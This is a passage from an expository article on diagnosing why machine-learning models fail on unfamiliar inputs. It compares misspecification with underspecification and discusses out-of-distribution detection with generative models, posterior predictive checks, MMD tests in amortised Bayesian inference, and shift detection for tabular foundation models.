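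A change in the relation between inputs and outputs should affect identically trained networks in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so the best predictor for those photographs has to use them. If a clinic runs the classifier before a doctor has examined the lesion, there are no marks, and their absence no longer suggests that the lesion is benign.

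Earlier sections described two more alternatives to misspecification: too little data, as with the quadratic fitted to 16 observations, and faulty inference or optimisation, as when training stops early. The table shows how the error on unfamiliar data should change under each cause when a single thing is altered. Where the alteration is to add data, the new data come from the training distribution.

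| Cause | More training data | Larger model class | Weighting towards test inputs | Another random seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | Error levels off above the minimum | Error falls if the class gains what it lacked | Error falls if the inputs overlap | Little change |
| Underspecification | Little change, unless rare examples tell the predictors apart | Unpredictable | Little change, unless rare examples tell the predictors apart | Error changes, but not on familiar data |
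| Changed relation | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement | Little change |
| Too little data | Error falls towards the minimum | Error usually rises | Error usually rises, because fewer observations count | May change, but less as data accumulate |
| Faulty inference or optimisation | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Error often changes, on familiar data too |

These predictions are clearest for small models. Adding a squared term to a straight line changes only what the model can represent, but enlarging a neural network also changes which predictor training tends to find, so an improvement after enlarging a network is weaker evidence of misspecification. Weighting is also less informative for networks, because its effect fades when a network fits every training example. The seed test can also miss underspecification. With the always-black pixels described earlier,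 for example, an accurate Bayesian average would make the same mistake on every run.

### A dispute about generative models

The likelihood that a generative model assigns to a whole input, such as an image, is an unreliable test of whether the input is unfamiliar, because unfamiliar inputs can get higher likelihoods than familiar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, give higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Models trained on pictures of clothing likewise give higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing.

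*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) offers an explanation that requires no error in the model. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is almost 10¹² times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Yet 100 heads almost never occurs, because only one sequence has 100 heads, while about 2 × 10²³ sequences have 75. The typical set consists of the sequences whose log probability is close to the average, and nearly all samples come from it.

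Even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 could assign house numbers a high likelihood, as in the example of the 100 heads. If so, a detector should flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that a generalised version of this test works well. It concludes that the earlier failures are not "unequivocal evidence of model miscalibration per se".

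Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame the model rather than typical sets. The typical-set account requires that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 could produce an image of a house number, however rarely. They would not expect one even in infinitely many samples, though they admit that nobody can test this. They also consider the typical set arbitrary. For 100 flips of a coin biased toward heads, swapping one sequence with 75 heads for the all-heads sequence would give a set that is just as small and slightly more probable.

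If images of house numbers have zero probability under the true process, the model is wrong to give them any, but its error can be small. Suppose a million images are equally likely and 100 unfamiliar images are impossible. A model that moves one ten-thousandth of the total probability to those 100 makes each of them slightly more likely than any of the million. Its log loss rises by only 0.0001, and it generates an unfamiliar image about once in 10,000 draws. A model can therefore have good samples and a good test loss but still be useless for detecting unfamiliar images.

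"Model error" could still mean several things. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) attributes the failure to misspecification, citing a fitted Gaussian whose density is highest at a point that is very unusual in the data. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) found that these generative models learn local correlations between pixels that are not specific to their training images. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) points to the use of a single parameter setting, which ignores uncertainty about the model.

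An experiment by Zhang and colleagues helps narrow down the cause of failure. They trained PixelCNN++, a network that models images pixel by pixel, on pictures of clothing with five random seeds. A random clothing picture had a higher likelihood than a random digit only 9.7% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across seeds. They then trained the same architecture both to model clothing and to lower the likelihood of digits. The clothing picture then had the higher likelihood essentially every time, while the average log-likelihood of clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562.

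The model class therefore contains members that fit clothing well and reject digits, so the failure does not come from a class too limited to do both. The seed made almost no difference, so chance in training does not explain the failure either. Training runs consistently reach the same kind of solution, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the architecture combined with maximum likelihood training. This is underspecification in a broad sense, because two models that fit clothing almost equally well treat digits in opposite ways.

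A small misspecification could still contribute. The networks that reject digits fit clothing slightly worse, so maximum likelihood may produce large errors on rare images in exchange for a small average gain, as least squares did in the two-function example. Training larger networks on more pictures would help test this. The experiment doesn't refute the typical-set account either. If digits were possible but extremely rare among clothing pictures, a model could lower their likelihood with almost no effect on its average fit.

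### Posterior predictive checks

Other methods test for misspecification directly. In a posterior predictive check, the researcher draws parameters from the posterior, simulates a data set from each draw, and compares the real and simulated data on some feature.

Suppose a sequence of 100 coin tosses alternates between heads and tails. A model with independent tosses will learn a heads probability close to 1/2. Its simulated sequences switch between heads and tails about 49 times, give or take 5, but the real sequence switches 99 times, so the model clearly doesn't fit. Checking the number of heads would not reveal this, because the model learned its heads probability from that number, and its simulated sequences therefore average 50 heads, the same as the real one.

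Checking a model on the same data used to fit it makes the check conservative, meaning it flags misspecification too rarely. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* lists several remedies, including checking on held-out data and calibrating the check on simulated data sets. Calibration can be slow because each simulated data set requires computing a new posterior.

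### Distance from the simulations

Amortised inference makes it quick to compute posteriors repeatedly. As with a prior-data fitted network, a researcher trains a neural network on simulated data sets, but this network outputs an approximate posterior over the model's parameters. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) reports that this is several orders of magnitude faster than standard sampling.

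If the simulator is wrong, real data can look unlike anything in the network's training data. The network may then compute the wrong posterior even for the model it was meant to use, which adds an approximation error to the misspecification. A posterior predictive check is only an indirect test here, because it relies on that posterior.

Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, therefore test the data before computing a posterior. Part of their network compresses each data set into a few summary numbers, and an extra term in the training loss pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard Gaussian. They then measure how far the summaries of real data lie from those of simulated data, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

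MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b).

Here a and a′ are summaries of simulated data, b and b′ are summaries of real data, and k measures how similar two summaries are. With a suitable k, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The threshold for an alarm comes from MMDs between sets of simulated data.

One of their tests used a model of how people make quick decisions. They contaminated 10% of the simulated reaction times with fast guesses, very slow responses or both, then compared the network's posterior with one from a reliable but slow sampler.

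| Contamination | Error of the network's posterior | Distance in summary space |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The sampler used the same wrong model as the network, so the middle column measures only the error from faulty inference. Fixing the network's inference would make its posterior match the sampler's, which would still not account for the contamination.

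In a simpler test, Schmitt and colleagues trained a network to estimate the two means of a Gaussian. The error of its posterior generally grew as they moved the prior, the spread or the noise further from what it had trained on. When the network used two summary numbers, which are enough to estimate two means, the distance did not detect a wrong spread or wrong noise. With four, it detected both, but the posterior also became less accurate on such data. If the summaries leave out a feature, the distance can't detect a change in it, but the change is also less likely to distort the posterior.

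They also applied the test to the first weeks of COVID-19 in Germany and concluded that their epidemic model was well-specified for that period. That conclusion is too strong, because the test can miss wrong models when it has only one time series, as it did for Germany. In simulations with one series, it detected one wrong model 99.8% of the time but missed two others 21% and 37% of the time.

### Comparing two posteriors

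The predictively oriented posterior can stay spread out when a mixture predicts better than any single member of the class, whereas the ordinary posterior concentrates. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, first posted in 2025 and revised in October 2026, turns this difference into a test:

1. Compute both posteriors from the same data.
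2. At each training input, calculate the squared MMD between their predictive distributions, and average the results.
3. Simulate many data sets from the fitted model and repeat the calculation on each.
4. Raise an alarm if the real value is larger than, say, 95% of the simulated ones.

In small regression problems, the two posteriors' predictions had a similar spread when the model was correct. When the model was wrong, the predictively oriented posterior's predictions were much more spread out, and the test detected the difference. It did so more often with larger samples and less often with many parameters. The proof that the test keeps to its intended false alarm rate covers only some models that are linear in their parameters, and it depends on further conditions that remain unproved.

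For slow models, the paper suggests comparing the posteriors by eye. Its example reconstructs the speed of seismic waves in 441 cells from 256 simulated travel times between 16 sensors. With the right sensor positions, the two posteriors looked almost identical. With the wrong positions, they clearly differed, and the ordinary posterior was overconfident near the sensors.

Both versions of the test work only if a mixture does better than the best single member of the class. When the coin is fair and the class is the earlier one of coins with a heads probability of at least 0.6, no mixture does better than the 0.6 coin, so both posteriors settle on it. With enough data, the test then detects no misspecification, although the model is wrong.

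### Harmful and harmless shifts

An input can be unfamiliar without causing errors. Schmitt and colleagues trained a network to infer handwriting style from the digits 0 to 4 and tested it on 5 to 9. The nines were furthest from the training data in summary space but had the smallest errors of the new digits.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to detect only the shifts that reduce accuracy in tabular foundation models, which are prior-data fitted networks that take a labelled table as their prompt. The method needs a batch of unlabelled new rows and a separate set of labelled familiar rows, called the anchor. It records the network's predictions for the new rows, then briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict those predictions while still labelling the anchor correctly. If the new rows are like the familiar ones, these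 two aims conflict, and the loss on the anchor stays high. If the new rows are very different, the network's predictions for them can change without harming its predictions on the anchor, so the loss is lower. The method flags a shift when the anchor loss is unusually low compared with the losses for 50 familiar batches.

They tested the method on 14 shifts and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. With TabICL, one of the two networks tested, the method detected six of the seven harmful shifts at least 99% of the time and the seventh 71% of the time. On the seven harmless shifts, it raised false alarms 0%, 3%, 13%, 24%, 58%, 100% and 100% of the time. A plain MMD test also detected most of the harmful shifts, but it raised a false alarm every time on five of the harmless ones.

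These rates may somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Nguyen and colleagues chose a learning rate for each case using data they knew to be shifted. They report similar average detection with a fixed learning rate. Their theory covers only severe shifts, and its main condition failed on all ten data sets where they checked it. The method does not cover changes in the relation between inputs and outputs.

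They also explain why such a monitor cannot track harm perfectly. Under covariate shift, accuracy falls only if more of the new inputs come from regions where the model makes mistakes, and unlabelled inputs don't show where those regions are. Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause, because several of the explanations in the table predict lower accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

### Where there are no data

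In the earlier example, the curve x² and its lookalike are identical up to x = 1, after which the lookalike continues as the straight line 2x − 1. A model that predicts x² everywhere gives 4 at x = 2, but the true value is 3 if the curve straightens. Any test based only on data between 0 and 1 is equally likely to raise an alarm in both cases. If it raises one 90% of the time when the curve straightens, it also does so 90% of the time when the curve doesn't and the model is correct.

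D'Amour and colleagues found nearly the same problem in a correctly specified epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The early data determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day with either β = 0.7 and D = 2 or β = 0.25 and D = 20. But at the peak, about 4.5% of the population is infected at once with the first pair of values and about 48% with the second.

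Unlabelled test inputs show that people will use the model at x = 2, outside the training range. Where the training and test ranges overlap, they also make it possible to estimate the density ratio. They cannot show whether the prediction at x = 2 is right, because the inputs are the same whichever way the curve continues. Even recognising an unfamiliar input takes an assumption about what such inputs look like. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, for any score computed from one input at a time, there is some other distribution whose inputs the score detects no better than chance. *Position*, a critique of popular detection methods, points out that a classifier's own confidence can mislead too, since one trained on cats and dogs may confidently misclassify an aeroplane.

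A few labels for unfamiliar inputs can expose a failure and help to find its cause. If observations have noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, a single one at x = 2 will usually distinguish 4 from 3. Twenty labelled pixelated photographs would expose the failure of the ImageNet networks, which would get about 4 right instead of the 15 expected from ordinary photographs. If some member of the model class fits both the old data and the new labels, the class was rich enough and the original training produced the wrong one. If no member fits both, the class is misspecified for the wider range, or the relation has changed. New labels for familiar inputs can distinguish these two causes, because a changed relation may also show up there.

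Structural knowledge can replace some of the missing data. In the epidemic, medical records of how long patients stay infectious would determine D, and the early growth rate would then give β. For the curve, suppose we know from theory that its second derivative stays between −2 and 2. The training data give a height of 1 and a slope of 2 at x = 1, so the height at x = 2 must be between 2 and 4. This range doesn't determine how the curve continues, but the straight line fitted between 0 and 1 predicts 1.83, so it must be wrong at x = 2 even though nobody has measured the curve there.
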